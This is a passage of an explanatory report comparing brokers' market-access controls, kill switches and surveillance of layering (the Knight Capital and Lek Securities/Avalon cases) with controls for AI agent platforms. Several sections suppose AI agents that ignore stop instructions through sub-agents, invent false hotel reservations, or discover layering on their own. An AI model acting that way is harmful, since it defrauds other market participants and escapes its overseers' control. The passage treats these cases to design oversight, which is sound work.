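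A narrow stop works only if the broker knows where the fault is. Knight's staff did not know, so they needed to stop the whole router, including the seven good servers. This would have interrupted service to many customers whose orders were fine, but leaving it running cost $10 million a minute.

#### The harm of a wrong stop

Stopping a customer's trading can cause losses, because traders often place orders that offset one another. A fund might buy $10 million of shares and plan to sell $10 million of share index futures to protect itself against a market fall. If the broker stops the fund between the two trades and the market then falls 3%, the fund loses about $300,000 because it couldn't sell the futures. A mistaken stop can also hurt other traders if it removes a firm that was supplying many of the market's buy and sell offers.

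For these reasons, RTS 6 refers to an "orderly withdrawal" from the market as well as to immediate cancellation. A broker might block a customer's new purchases but allow sales that reduce its risk. That takes more judgement than cancelling every order at once, and the broker needs to work out the procedure beforehand.

### Approving every action in advance

Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in her speech *Agents of change* that keeping a human "in the loop for all agent actions" was probably unrealistic for AI agents. She said that more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks might be necessary. Regulators might therefore be unable to rely on having a person approve each action beforehand, even if they would prefer this because stopping an algorithm is so difficult.

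Her remark also covered agents that shop and pay, but trading shows the problem most plainly. Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second. If a person needed five seconds to approve each one, Knight would have needed about 7,500 people working continuously. They would have spotted the fault almost immediately, but no firm could run an automated business that way. RTS 6 lets the algorithm send orders without waiting for a person's approval, but requires people to watch the trading and be able to intervene.

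Breeden also warned of a danger that no single broker could deal with. If many AI agents respond in the same way to the same event, they could worsen a market fall even though each customer's trading looks reasonable to its own broker. She said simulations could help show whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. The Bank of England is experimenting with such simulations alongside Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks.

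In the Reuters report *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, Seers said Breeden's speech signalled a need for AI-specific regulation, after the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were enough. The speech was more tentative than that, because Breeden said only that regulators must keep asking whether existing frameworks are sufficient, and she did not propose a particular rule. She also said trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research.

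### Stopping an AI agent in the middle of a task

An agent platform could add the control Knight lacked more easily than a broker could, because the platform often has the user's request, while a broker rarely knows what a customer told its algorithm to do. The platform could compare the request with the agent's actions and raise an alert if, for example, the shopkeeper asked for one delivery and the agent has placed six orders.

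The speed of alerts should depend on how fast harm can build up. A five-second limit would be unnecessarily strict for an agent that places one order a day, and too lenient for one that can delete a thousand files a second. The platform's own staff, or an automatic control, must be able to respond, because the user may be asleep. The platform should also give connected services an emergency contact, as brokers must do for venues, because a service such as the wholesaler may be the first to notice a problem.

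#### Orders, queues and credentials

Telling an agent to stop is not a reliable kill switch, because the agent may misread the instruction or have started other agents that never receive it. The platform needs a control outside the agent. For the shopkeeper's purchasing agent, a full stop could involve these steps:

1. Block new actions by the agent and any sub-agents it has started.
2. Hold everything in the queue, such as an order scheduled for 2 a.m. or an email waiting to go out.
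3. Cancel orders that the wholesaler has accepted but not yet shipped.
4. Revoke the agent's permission to use the wholesaler's account.
5. Give the shopkeeper a list of what the agent finished, what the platform cancelled, and what remains uncertain.

The queue needs its own step because a separate program may send the queued actions even after the agent has stopped. When the agent restarts, the platform should not simply release them, because the shopkeeper may have bought the crates by telephone in the meantime.

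Revoking the permission comes late in this list because the platform may need it to cancel the outstanding orders. If someone has stolen the credentials, though, the platform should revoke them first and ask the wholesaler to cancel the orders. If the stolen credentials include a password, the shopkeeper would have to change it and end any open sessions, because the thief could still use the password after the platform deleted its own copy.

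Stopping an agent will leave the status of some actions uncertain. If the agent sent an order just before the stop and the wholesaler's confirmation never arrived, the platform cannot tell from its own log whether the order went through. Resending it could produce two deliveries, so the platform should check with the wholesaler first, much as RTS 6 requires firms to compare their logs with the venue's.

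#### Half-finished tasks

Suppose the shopkeeper asks an agent to move the shop to a cheaper insurer, and the platform stops the agent after it cancels the old policy but before it buys the new one. The stop has worked technically, because no order is outstanding and no credential is still active. But the shop is now uninsured, which leaves the shopkeeper worse off than if the agent had finished or never started.

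The platform could reduce this risk by making agents do the steps in a safer order. If the agent bought the new policy before cancelling the old one, a stop in between would leave the shop paying for two policies, which is a smaller problem and easier to fix. For tasks that have no safe order, the platform could mark points where the agent may pause and let it reach the next one before stopping, unless the next step is the dangerous one. If neither approach works, somebody has to take over the task quickly.

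In *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, technology blogger Hemingway (2026) tested both kinds of stop. He tried a hard stop from outside the agent, a spending ceiling, a pause that needs human approval, and a control that interrupts an agent stuck in a loop. He recommends combining them with controls that cover a whole fleet of agents and that "fail closed", meaning that agents stop if the control itself breaks down. This design is safer against runaway agents, but a fault in the kill switch could interrupt every customer's tasks at once.

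He also recommends rollback, which means returning to an earlier state. Knight's experience is a reason to stop the agents first. If a platform returned to an older model while its agents were still working, that model might misinterpret newer instructions or tools, much as Knight's old code responded to a setting whose meaning had changed.

#### Stopping many customers' agents

A faulty model update could affect 50,000 customers on the same morning. The platform would then need to stop agents by model version, as CQG's page can cancel orders by algorithm. But this could leave 50,000 tasks half done, too many for staff to sort out one by one. The platform might do better to block new tasks, halt the riskiest actions immediately, and let harmless work finish.

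Customers also need their own plans for a shutdown. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, warns that a kill switch could disrupt daily operations around the world and that organisations must prepare for a shutdown. A mistaken shutdown would do much less harm to a shop that can still order by telephone than to one whose staff no longer know how.

Public debate about AI kill switches often concerns larger shutdowns than these. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) compare the switches with the safety systems that halt refineries and chemical plants when conditions become hazardous. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) objects that lawmakers who want kill switches haven't made clear who would use them, what they would shut off, or when that would be justified.

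For an agent platform, the trading rules give fairly definite answers to the first two questions. The platform and the connected service would each have their own switch, able to stop a single customer or all of them. The rules give less guidance on when to use it. RTS 6 requires firms to write a policy for their kill functionality but does not set a threshold. Knight's staff could see the positions growing but had no instruction to disconnect.

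## Detecting abuse by a customer the broker profits from

Limits and kill switches work best against accidents, which tend to produce orders that are too large or too numerous. A customer trying to deceive other traders can keep every order small and sensibly priced. To catch this, a broker has to look for patterns across the orders, and it may lose a profitable customer if it finds abuse.

### How valid orders add up to manipulation

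Layering, also known as spoofing, is a form of market manipulation. A trader places orders he does not intend to carry out, often at several prices, to create a false impression of supply or demand. When other traders react, he trades in the opposite direction at a better price and cancels the false orders.

The SEC's *Complaint* of March 2017 against the New York broker Lek Securities and its customer Avalon, a day-trading firm based in Kiev, describes a trade from May 2013. An Avalon trader wanted to sell 730 shares of IBM, and the best available bid was $208.47. In two seconds, the trader placed 18 orders to buy a total of 1,800 shares at generally rising prices. Other traders saw what looked like new demand and raised their bids. The trader sold the 730 shares at $208.54, then cancelled the outstanding buy orders. The extra 7 cents a share came to about $51.

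The false orders averaged 100 shares each, worth about $21,000, so ordinary limits on size, value and message rate would have let them through. A broker cannot ban cancellations either, because honest traders routinely cancel orders as prices change.

Avalon also moved share prices to profit from options, according to the SEC. In October 2014 it bought 32,549 shares of Deckers, a footwear company, in under nine minutes, and the price rose from $94.36 to about $95.14. This lowered the price of put options, which gain value when a share falls. Avalon bought the options and then sold the shares, which helped push the share price back down. It then sold the options, making $54,640 on them and losing $29,707 on the shares. A broker that reviewed shares and options separately would have seen a loss and a profit but not the link between them.

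### Surveillance after the trade

Surveillance staff at a US broker must get reports of completed trades immediately, but they have longer to search them for manipulation. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the SEC's final release on the Market Access Rule, explains that this search only has to be timely.

To detect layering, the broker has to examine cancelled orders as well as completed trades. In the IBM example, reports of completed trades would show the sale but not the cancelled orders that made it profitable. The rule's text in the Code of Federal Regulations supports this by requiring controls reasonably designed to ensure compliance with all regulatory requirements that apply to market access. FINRA advises brokers that offer several access systems to combine their records promptly and review trading across all of them for manipulative patterns.

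In the EU, Article 17(5) of MiFID II requires brokers to monitor the trading of clients with direct electronic access for possible market abuse. RTS 6 also requires automated surveillance of both the firm's and its clients' trading for manipulation. Manipulation alerts can arrive the next trading day, but alerts about disorderly trading must arrive within five seconds.

#### Finding layering in the records

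For the court case against Lek Securities and Avalon, the SEC hired an expert, Terrence Hendershott, to search almost six years of Avalon's orders. The judge, Denise Cote, in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Lek Securities Corporation et al*, described his method. He called the side of the market with more orders "loud" and the other side "quiet", and looked for groups of orders that met five tests:

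- The trader placed both buy and sell orders in the same stock.
- Every order ended in a trade or a cancellation within 60 seconds.
- The loud side had at least twice as many visible orders, and twice as many shares in them, as the quiet side.
- At least three times as many shares traded on the quiet side as on the loud side.
- The trader placed no loud order more than one second after the last quiet order had traded or been cancelled.

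About 2 million groups met the first three tests, and 675,504 met all five. These groups made up less than 5% of Avalon's trading volume but more than 45% of its trading revenue. They earned more than $21 million, or about $31 each.

Hendershott also checked whether Avalon was acting as a market maker. A market maker that owns shares typically tries to sell some. When Avalon owned shares at the start of one of these groups, it placed more buy orders than sell orders 88% of the time.

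David Ross, an expert for the broker, objected that order patterns cannot establish what a trader intended. He also noted that Hendershott's ratios did not come from any law or peer-reviewed article, and that over seven months in 2016 FINRA had flagged only a fifth as many cases. These are reasonable objections to calling any single group of orders manipulation, but they are less persuasive when there are hundreds of thousands of groups, and Cote allowed Hendershott to testify. A broker's surveillance staff also need less proof than a court, since their first step is to ask the customer for an explanation.

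### Lek Securities and Avalon

Most of the evidence about the broker's conduct comes from the SEC's complaint and a 2019 settlement order by the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). Lek Securities neither admitted nor denied the exchange's findings.

Several of the people at Lek Securities best placed to notice abuse by Avalon had ties to that customer. Sergey Pustelnik brought Avalon to the firm in late 2010, just after his previous employer, another broker, had ended his registration and closed the account that Avalon's traders were using. Lek Securities made him a registered representative on the Avalon account and paid him half of the commissions it generated. According to the SEC, he also secretly shared control of Avalon with its named owner, his friend Nathan Fayyer. Lek Securities also hired Pustelnik's brother-in-law and a former Avalon employee to work on the account.

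From 2012 to 2016, Avalon generated more commissions, fees and rebates for Lek Securities than any other customer. Fayyer advertised Avalon to one trader as "one of the very few places that still allow layering".

#### The warnings

In May 2012 another trader told Samuel Lek, the broker's founder and chief executive, by email that his group used hundreds of orders to "push stock price and then cancel them". Samuel Lek replied that regulators considered this illegal, "even though I do not agree with their position". The NYSE concluded that he apparently turned the group down because it would not trade enough. Within about a month, the group had opened accounts through Avalon and was trading through Lek Securities anyway. According to the SEC, Samuel Lek learned of this in 2014 but did not restrict the group.

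FINRA told the broker in September 2012 that Avalon's trading looked like layering. Samuel Lek answered that Avalon was making markets. Exchanges, other brokers and FINRA kept sending warnings, which by 2016 came every month.

The broker also made Avalon help pay for the resulting legal work. The NYSE found that the broker took $300,000 to $400,000 from Avalon for legal expenses in 2013 alone. These payments reduced the cost of regulatory inquiries to the broker, which weakened one of its reasons to drop the customer.

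#### A control that the customer could loosen

On February 1, 2013, Lek Securities introduced an automatic control against layering. It blocked further orders from a trader when the difference between the number of their buy orders and sell orders reached 10. Samuel Lek later testified that the control "virtually had the effect of shutting down" Avalon.

Avalon complained, and Pustelnik asked for a threshold of 75. An officer of the broker had offered to raise the threshold if Avalon could explain why its strategy was not layering. By about February 13, the broker had raised it to 100 for Avalon's account and 20 for the smaller accounts within it. The NYSE found that the broker had also told Fayyer how the control worked.

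The original threshold would not have been enough either. The SEC alleged that the control worked only if the trader's genuine order was already in the market, so a trader could avoid it by placing the false orders first. The trader who emailed Samuel Lek in 2012 had described placing them first.

In July 2013 the exchange operator Bats threatened to end the broker's access to one of its exchanges. Layering alerts there fell from 1,247 on July 23 to none by July 29. According to the SEC, this was because the broker had started sending Avalon's orders to other exchanges. The drop therefore shows that the broker could control Avalon's orders, but not that it had a good way to separate layering from legitimate trading. The NYSE drew a stronger conclusion, that the broker could have prevented layering whenever it wanted.

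Another broker's response is better evidence that Lek Securities could have done more. In early 2013 Pustelnik moved the options scheme to an account at a different broker, which flagged it as potentially manipulative within a month. He then moved it back to Lek Securities. FINRA had questioned the same strategy in August 2012, but Lek Securities had reviewed and approved it. The firm later upgraded its technology to make the strategy work faster.

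#### Admissions, findings and the verdict

The legal outcomes support different claims about the broker and its customer.

| Parties | Outcome | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Lek Securities and Samuel Lek, against the SEC | Settlement, October 2019 | They admitted that Avalon's trading through the firm broke securities law |
| Lek Securities and Samuel Lek, against the exchanges | Settlement, 2019 | The NYSE found that they aided the layering, which they neither admitted nor denied |
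| Avalon, Fayyer and Pustelnik, against the SEC | Jury verdict, November 2019 | The jury found them liable on all counts, for both schemes |

Lek Securities and Samuel Lek settled before the trial, so the jury did not decide whether they had knowingly helped Avalon. The admission described in the SEC's settlement announcement (SEC, 2019) concerned Avalon's trading, not what the broker knew. The claim that they knowingly helped rests on the SEC's allegations and the exchange's findings, although the emails make it hard to believe that the broker was merely careless. The verdict does cover Pustelnik, who was the firm's registered representative for nearly four years.

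Lek Securities paid the SEC a $1 million penalty and about $526,000 in profits and interest, and Samuel Lek paid $420,000. The SEC barred him from the industry but allowed him to reapply after ten years. The exchange settlement barred him permanently and fined the firm $900,000.

The SEC (2019) put the illicit profit at more than $25 million when it announced the verdict. The court ordered Avalon, Fayyer and Pustelnik to pay $7.5 million each. An appeals court upheld those penalties (SEC, 2022), and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case (Mealey's, *High Court Declines Review Of Appeal In Market Manipulation Suit*, 2023).

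### The overseer's conflict of interest

A credit limit protects the broker's own money, so the broker has a good reason to enforce it. Manipulation mostly harms people on the other side of the trade, while the broker still collects its commission. The NYSE found that the controls at Lek Securities dealt mainly with credit and financial risk, as one would expect from these incentives. Wedbush's profit-based bonuses created a similar conflict of interest.

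The law tries to deter brokers from ignoring abuse. A broker that knowingly or recklessly gives a customer substantial help in breaking the law can be liable for aiding the violation, as well as for its own poor controls. The SEC accused both Lek Securities and Samuel Lek of aiding violations. It also charged them under an antifraud provision that covers negligence, so it did not have to prove knowledge for every claim.

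Charging managers personally matters because a fine on the firm may cost them little. Samuel Lek was the broker's majority owner, chief executive and chief compliance officer, so the person responsible for policing the firm's best customer also profited most from keeping that customer. The NYSE found that he negligently or recklessly caused the firm's violations of the Market Access Rule.

The settlements also required an independent monitor for three years. The broker had to act within one business day if the monitor recommended suspending a foreign customer during an investigation, and within two if the monitor recommended ending the relationship. The broker paid the monitor, which could have created another conflict of interest. But FINRA could object to the broker's choice of monitor, and the monitor could not work for the firm in any other role until two years after the job ended.

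These measures came late. FINRA began asking about Avalon's trading in 2012, but the SEC did not sue until March 2017, when it also announced an emergency order freezing Avalon's assets at the broker. Hendershott estimated that Avalon earned $12 million of its layering revenue in 2015 and 2016, after years of warnings. The threat from Bats changed the broker's behaviour in less than a week, at least on that exchange, because losing access would have hurt its business immediately.

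### Patterns across many AI agents

An agent platform that charges for each action would have much the same conflict. Suppose a hotel owner uses a platform to run 300 agents. Every Friday, each agent reserves a room with free cancellation at one of 20 rival hotels. The rivals look full, so travellers book with the owner, and the agents then cancel. If the platform charges 10 cents an action, it earns $60 each Friday from the 600 reservations and cancellations.

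Each rival sees about 15 ordinary reservations, perhaps under different names. The platform can see that all 300 came from one customer, whose agents cancelled nearly all of them. It could compare this cancellation rate with those of similar customers, as FINRA's surveillance compared Lek Securities with the rest of the market. The NYSE reported that one in 13 orders at Lek was false, versus one in 3,143 elsewhere.

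The pattern might still have an innocent explanation. A travel agency could reserve 300 rooms for a conference and cancel them when the organisers postpone it. The platform should ask the customer for an explanation before closing the account, but it should not let the salesperson who handles the account decide whether the explanation is good enough. At Lek Securities, Pustelnik assured colleagues that Avalon's trading was not layering while he was taking a share of the proceeds.

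A customer could also divide the work between platforms. FINRA's surveillance detected 485,011 suspected cases of layering in which the trade carried Lek Securities' identifier but the cancelled orders carried another. FINRA could match the trades to the cancelled orders because it sees orders from many brokers. Agent platforms have no obvious equivalent of FINRA, so a platform that saw only the reservations at half of the rival hotels might miss the scheme.

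#### The privacy cost of looking

Brokers' customers worried about who would see their trading records. The SEC replied in its Federal Register release that only appropriate surveillance staff had to receive the reports of completed trades, and that it expected brokers to keep the information confidential. An AI agent's records could reveal far more than a list of trades, since they might include private emails, medical appointments and everything the user asked for.

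Even an accurate system would expose many innocent people if staff read the full records of everyone it flagged. Suppose a platform has a million customers, of whom 1,000 are abusive, and its system flags 90% of the abusive customers and 1% of the others. It would flag 900 abusive customers and 9,990 innocent ones, so only about one in twelve flagged customers would have done anything wrong.

The platform could reduce this problem by checking counts, times and cancellations first, without opening messages. Most of Hendershott's tests needed only this kind of information. Staff could then ask the customer for an explanation, and read the messages only if the answer did not resolve the matter. This would work for the hotel scheme, but not for abuse that depends on what a message says, such as 300 agents each sending one fraudulent email.

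If platforms shared records, they would catch more of the schemes that customers split among several of them, but more companies would also see what people do with their agents. The platforms could limit this harm by sharing only alerts about particular accounts.

### When nobody intended the pattern

Avalon's traders acted knowingly, but an AI agent might produce the same pattern without anyone intending it. Suppose a user tells an agent to get the best price for some shares, and the agent finds that it gets better prices after placing and cancelling orders on the other side of the market. The user may never have heard of layering, and the developer may not have trained the model to do it.

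In a July 2026 commentary on LexBlog, lawyers at Husch Blackwell argue that existing US law fits this situation badly. US futures law, for example, treats an order as spoofing only if the trader meant to cancel it before anyone could trade against it. Many other fraud and manipulation rules assume a person who acted intentionally or recklessly. The lawyers say it is unclear who, if anyone, has the necessary state of mind when an autonomous agent makes the decision. They expect the developer, the platform and the user to dispute who is responsible.

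In Avalon's appeal, *SEC v. Vali Mgmt. Partners* (2022), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit approved a jury instruction that intent is sometimes all that separates manipulation from legitimate trading. It also held that the SEC did not need to prove an artificial effect on the market. The same series of orders might therefore be illegal if a person planned it but lawful if an AI agent found it by accident, even though other traders would lose the same amount.

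The duty to supervise avoids much of this problem. The Market Access Rule requires a broker to have reasonably designed controls, whatever the customer intended. A broker that cannot detect layering has broken the rule even if the only customer doing it is a malfunctioning program.

For the first few hours, a broker could plausibly argue that its controls only have to ensure compliance with the law, and that unintended layering is not illegal. But to find out whether anyone intended the layering, the broker has to detect the pattern and ask. If it then warns the user and the user leaves the agent running, the user has knowingly allowed the layering to continue. If the broker also keeps the connection open, it risks a claim that it knowingly or recklessly helped.

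If brokers had no duty to look for abuse, this reasoning would reward ignorance, because a firm that never checked for suspicious patterns could say it never knew about them. The firm would also have a financial reason not to check, since it would keep the customer's fees. A duty to supervise makes failing to check a violation in itself.

A law or contract would have to impose a similar duty on other agent platforms. The hotel owner might have told the agents only to fill the hotel, and the agents might have devised the false reservations themselves. A regulator could still ask whether the platform had reasonable checks for mass cancellations and how quickly it acted on an alert. The platform should stop the reservations before it works out what the owner intended, because the rival hotels lose the same business either way.

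## Reviewing the controls, and what the enforcement record shows

Regulators cannot watch every broker's controls every day, so US and EU rules require brokers to review their own controls once a year and keep written evidence for examiners. But Merrill Lynch and Knight Capital both reviewed their controls without fixing the faults that disrupted the market.

### The annual review in the United States

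The Market Access Rule, as published in the Federal Register, requires a broker to have written procedures for reviewing its market access business at least once a year to make sure its controls are effective overall. The chief executive must then certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. The broker keeps the certificate and the review papers in its own records, and examiners can ask to see them.

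The certificate makes it hard for a chief executive to claim that market access was somebody else's job. But it is only as reliable as the review behind it, since the head of a large firm will not have tested thousands of limits personally. In a small firm, the chief executive may be certifying his own work. Samuel Lek, for example, was both chief executive and chief compliance officer of Lek Securities.

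The SEC brought its first enforcement action under the rule against Knight in October 2013, partly because Knight had reviewed its controls poorly. According to the SEC, Knight mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It paid too little attention to what could go wrong, such as a malfunction in its order router, and did not adequately consider the root causes of earlier incidents. Its 2012 certificate also omitted the required statement that its controls complied with the rule.

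Merrill Lynch's reviews had the same weakness. Suppose a broker limits orders to 5 million shares. A reviewer could send a test order for 5,000,001 shares, see the system block it, and record a pass. For a stock that trades 79,000 shares a day, a better test would be an order for 500,000. The system would let it through, showing the reviewer that the limit was far too high for that stock.

FINRA recommends testing controls against different scenarios, such as a large order in a thinly traded or high-priced security. It also advises brokers to keep the data that supports each limit, and to verify that they still have exclusive control over the checks on sponsored customers. Its examiners have found firms with no record of which systems, controls and limits their annual review covered. A review therefore needs to start with an inventory like Knight's, although Knight treated the inventory as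 most of the review.

The review also has to account for changes in the law. The SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026) proposes repealing the rule against trading at a worse price than another venue displays, and amending the Market Access Rule to match. If the SEC adopts the proposal, brokers may no longer need controls on intermarket sweep orders, the type that one of Wedbush's customers sent without permission.

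### The European self-assessment

Article 9 of RTS 6 requires an investment firm to assess itself every year and produce a validation report. The report must cover four things:

- the firm's trading systems, algorithms and strategies
- its governance and its process for approving algorithms
- its plans for continuing business in an emergency
- its overall compliance with Article 17 of MiFID II

ESMA expects the firm to state whether it complies with each relevant article of RTS 6 and to explain its overall conclusion. The risk management function has primary responsibility for the assessment. The firm's internal audit function, if it has one, reviews the assessment, and senior management must approve it.

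This format makes gaps easier to find than a general certificate does. A supervisor can, for example, ask for the evidence behind the entry on kill functionality. But a firm can still write "compliant" beside a weak control, just as Merrill Lynch could truthfully have reported that it had a maximum order size.

The stress test in Article 10 is harder to satisfy on paper. Firms must test whether their systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. ESMA accepts that trades are harder to simulate than messages, because the test has to follow each trade from order creation to post-trade processing. It therefore asks for a reasonable level of assurance on trades.

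ESMA also wants national regulators to look at how firms consider AI in their self-assessments. RTS 6 does not mention AI, but it requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of the firm's algorithms and to be in continuous contact with people who know them in detail. A firm that left its AI entirely to the developers would not meet that requirement.

### What outside examiners find

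FINRA examines US brokers and describes the common faults it finds without naming the firms. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) still had a chapter on the Market Access Rule, 14 years after the rule took effect, as well as a new section on generative AI.

According to FINRA's findings, some firms excluded certain order types from their price checks. Others let an exchange set their financial limits, although the rule gives the broker exclusive control over them. Some did not review completed trades for manipulation. A firm that misunderstood the rule might have had one of these faults and still certified its compliance in good faith. FINRA does not say how many firms had each fault, so its findings are better evidence that these faults occur than of how common they are.

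A firm can also have a control and hardly use it. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Fines Firm for Trade Surveillance Failures* describes a broker whose surveillance system generated nearly 150,000 alerts. Staff closed most of them without investigating, often in bulk on the same day. The firm's procedures did not explain how to assess an alert or when to involve a supervisor. FINRA brought the case under its general supervision rules, and the firm agreed to pay $1 million. An annual review would have missed the problem if it recorded only that the system produced alerts and staff closed them.

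In 2024 ESMA and national regulators reviewed how investment firms across the EU used pre-trade controls. They wanted to learn how firms were meeting the requirements, whether the controls were adequate in each country, and where firms needed more guidance. Most firms had built the controls into their trading and risk management, but ESMA concluded that practices were "often divergent and not always robust".

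The joint review is valuable because it included firms that had not had an accident. But ESMA's briefing does not report how many firms took part or how many fell short, so "not always" could mean 5% of firms or 50%. The resulting guidance came out in February 2026, almost four years after the Nordic flash crash that prompted the review.

### Six cases from 2013 to 2026

The table lists six well-documented cases about brokers' controls. It is a selection, not a complete record.

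| Year | Broker | Authority and penalty | Who caused the trouble | Visible accident? | Time from conduct to sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Knight | SEC, $12 million | Knight's own order router | Yes | 14 months |
| 2014 | Wedbush | SEC, $2.44 million | Customers' traders | No | 3 years 4 months |
| 2016 | Merrill Lynch | SEC, $12.5 million | Merrill's handling of customers' orders | Yes | About 4 years |
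| 2019 | Lek Securities | SEC, $1 million; exchanges, $900,000 | A customer's traders | No | About 7 years |
| 2024 | Citigroup | FCA, £27.8 million; Prudential Regulation Authority, £33.9 million | Citigroup's own trader | Yes | 2 years |
| 2026 | TD Securities | Nasdaq Texas, $85,000 | No particular trader | No | More than 4 years |

Where the conduct continued for some time, the last column counts from when it began, except for Lek Securities, where it counts from FINRA's first warning in 2012. The penalties exclude returned profits and payments by individuals.

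Three of the six cases arose from the broker's own systems or staff, two arose from customers' traders, and the TD Securities case was about the controls themselves. All three broker failures caused visible accidents, but neither customer case did. Six cases are too few to establish a general pattern, and customers can cause sudden accidents too, as Southwest Securities' loss in 2009 shows.

Still, the difference affects how authorities learn about a problem. Anyone watching share prices could tell that something had gone wrong at Knight. In the Wedbush and Lek Securities cases, exchanges and regulators had to notice suspicious trading in their records and ask the broker about it. If regulators had acted only after accidents, they would probably have missed both cases.

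The Market Access Rule clearly covers a customer's faulty algorithm, but neither customer case involved one, so the cases provide little evidence of how well brokers handle them. This is a significant gap in the precedent for AI agents, because an agent that makes a mistake while acting for its user is closer to a faulty algorithm than to Avalon's deliberate manipulation.

None of the six is a sanction by an EU regulator against a broker over its clients' direct electronic access (DEA), and ESMA's 2026 briefing does not cite one. This is poor evidence of how many such sanctions exist, because national regulators impose them and publish their decisions separately.

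### TD Securities and the faults that stayed

The smallest penalty in the table was for failings that lasted almost four and a half years. FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* dates them from at least November 2021 to April 2026. They began at Cowen and Company, a broker that merged into TD Securities in December 2024.

According to FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures*, one of the broker-dealer's controls blocked an order only if it exceeded five times the stock's average daily volume over the previous 20 days. For a stock that trades 79,000 shares a day, this would allow an order for 395,000. The broker-dealer later cut the limit to 30% of daily volume, or 23,700 shares in this example.

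Another control allowed prices up to 5% away from the market for shares above $50, although the exchange's guideline for a clearly erroneous trade was 3%. An order to buy a $100 share at $104 could therefore pass the firm's check and produce a trade that the exchange might consider clearly erroneous. Until July 2025, the firm also had no adequate system for reviewing traders' decisions to override soft blocks.

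Cowen did not apply its price check when a client electronically amended an existing order. Citadel Securities had a similar gap, according to FX News Group's *Citadel Securities gets a slap on the wrist for violating Nasdaq rules*. One of its replacement orders went to an exchange with a limit price of $5,393 when the best offer was $54.03, probably because someone had left out a decimal point. The fault led to no requests to cancel trades as clearly erroneous, so it would not appear in a count of visible accidents.

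The two accounts of the TD Securities settlement differ on the firm's disciplinary history. FX News Group wrote that neither TD Securities nor Cowen had a relevant disciplinary history. According to FindKnowDo, Cowen had settled with four self-regulatory organisations in September 2023 over the same volume limit and the same failure to supervise soft blocks. Cowen told them it had fixed the problems or was fixing them, but it did not fix them, and Nasdaq Texas treated this as an aggravating factor. FindKnowDo's account is more likely to be right because it is more specific about the settlement's terms.

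If it is right, four regulators accepted a promise that nobody checked well enough. The new fine was a weak response, at about $1,600 for each month of the failings. Even the $225,000 total for this and a similar matter comes to about $4,200 a month, which a large firm could pay more easily than it could rebuild a control system.

Some settlements require the broker to hire an outside expert as follow-up, as Knight and Wedbush both had to. GRIP's *Clearing firm fined for surveillance lapses related to potentially manipulative trading* reports that Velox Clearing agreed to pay $500,000 and retain a consultant to review how it detects manipulation.

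### Penalties compared with losses and profits

Knight's $12 million penalty was about 2.6% of the more than $460 million it lost, so it can have added little to the firm's reasons for wanting better controls. Citigroup's two UK fines, by contrast, came to roughly $78 million at the exchange rate of the time, more than its $48 million trading loss. But both brokers lost a lot of money through their own mistakes and would have had good reason to prevent another even without a fine.

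Penalties matter more when the broker profits from a customer's trading and other people suffer the harm. Yet the penalties in the two customer cases were much smaller than Knight's. Wedbush's sponsored customers traded about 10 billion shares a month, so over 18 months its penalty came to about one dollar for every 74,000 shares.

Lek Securities paid the SEC a penalty of about twice the profits and interest it returned. That might deter a broker that expected regulators to act quickly and reliably. But suppose a broker makes $500,000 a year from an abusive customer and thinks there is a 50% chance that a regulator will act after seven years. By then it would have made $3.5 million, so the arrangement would be worthwhile unless the broker expected to pay at least $7 million if caught.

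The risk of losing market access deters brokers as well as fines do. For a broker whose business depends on that access, losing it would be far worse than any penalty in the table, as Lek Securities' quick response to the threat from Bats suggests.

### Why counting cases cannot measure prevention

Enforcement cases usually begin with a failed control. When a control works, the order never reaches the exchange, and the broker has no accident to report. In 2022, Citigroup's hard blocks stopped $248 billion of orders, which the public knows about only because other orders in the same basket got through.

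The number of cases also depends on what regulators choose to pursue. InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026) reported an analysis by the law firm Eversheds Sutherland, which counted 431 FINRA disciplinary actions of all kinds in 2025, down from 552 in 2024 and more than 1,300 in 2015. Brian Rubin, who co-wrote the analysis, attributed the fall partly to a strong stock market, fewer brokers, and FINRA's efforts to resolve problems without formal enforcement. The fall could have happened for these reasons even if brokers' controls had not improved.

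The total value of fines, however, rose from $59 million in 2024 to $75 million in 2025. A single $26 million fine accounted for the increase. Anyone could therefore use the 2025 figures to argue either that enforcement had weakened or that it had strengthened.

Counting accidents directly would be better, but large ones are rare. Suppose there would be a disaster on Knight's scale every four years on average without the Market Access Rule, and the rule halves that rate. Over eight years, regulators would expect one disaster instead of two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. US regulators also introduced other safeguards after the flash crash, including automatic trading pauses for individual stocks, so they could not credit the whole improvement to the rule.

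Brokers have more useful evidence in their counts of blocked orders, but a blocked order would not necessarily have caused an accident. Many of the orders rejected in Nandi and colleagues' simulated market were harmless.

A broker could take a random sample of 200 blocked orders and check what the customers did next. If customers resubmitted 150 unchanged and corrected 50, the control probably caught about 50 real mistakes. The broker could then estimate what those 50 orders would have cost. A regulator that collected such estimates from many brokers would learn much more about what the controls prevent than it can from settlements.

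### The rule's effect on trading costs

Most of the rule took effect in July 2011, but brokers had until November 30 that year to introduce the checks on credit and capital limits. In *Unfiltered market access and liquidity*, Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues (2021) used the November deadline to study whether the checks made shares cheaper or more expensive to trade.

The study covered 120 US stocks from October 2011 to January 2012, 40 each from large, medium and small companies, with one observation per stock per trading day, or 9,600 in total. It compared each stock with itself before and after November 30, adjusting for a general trend and for changes in the stock's price, volatility and trading volume.

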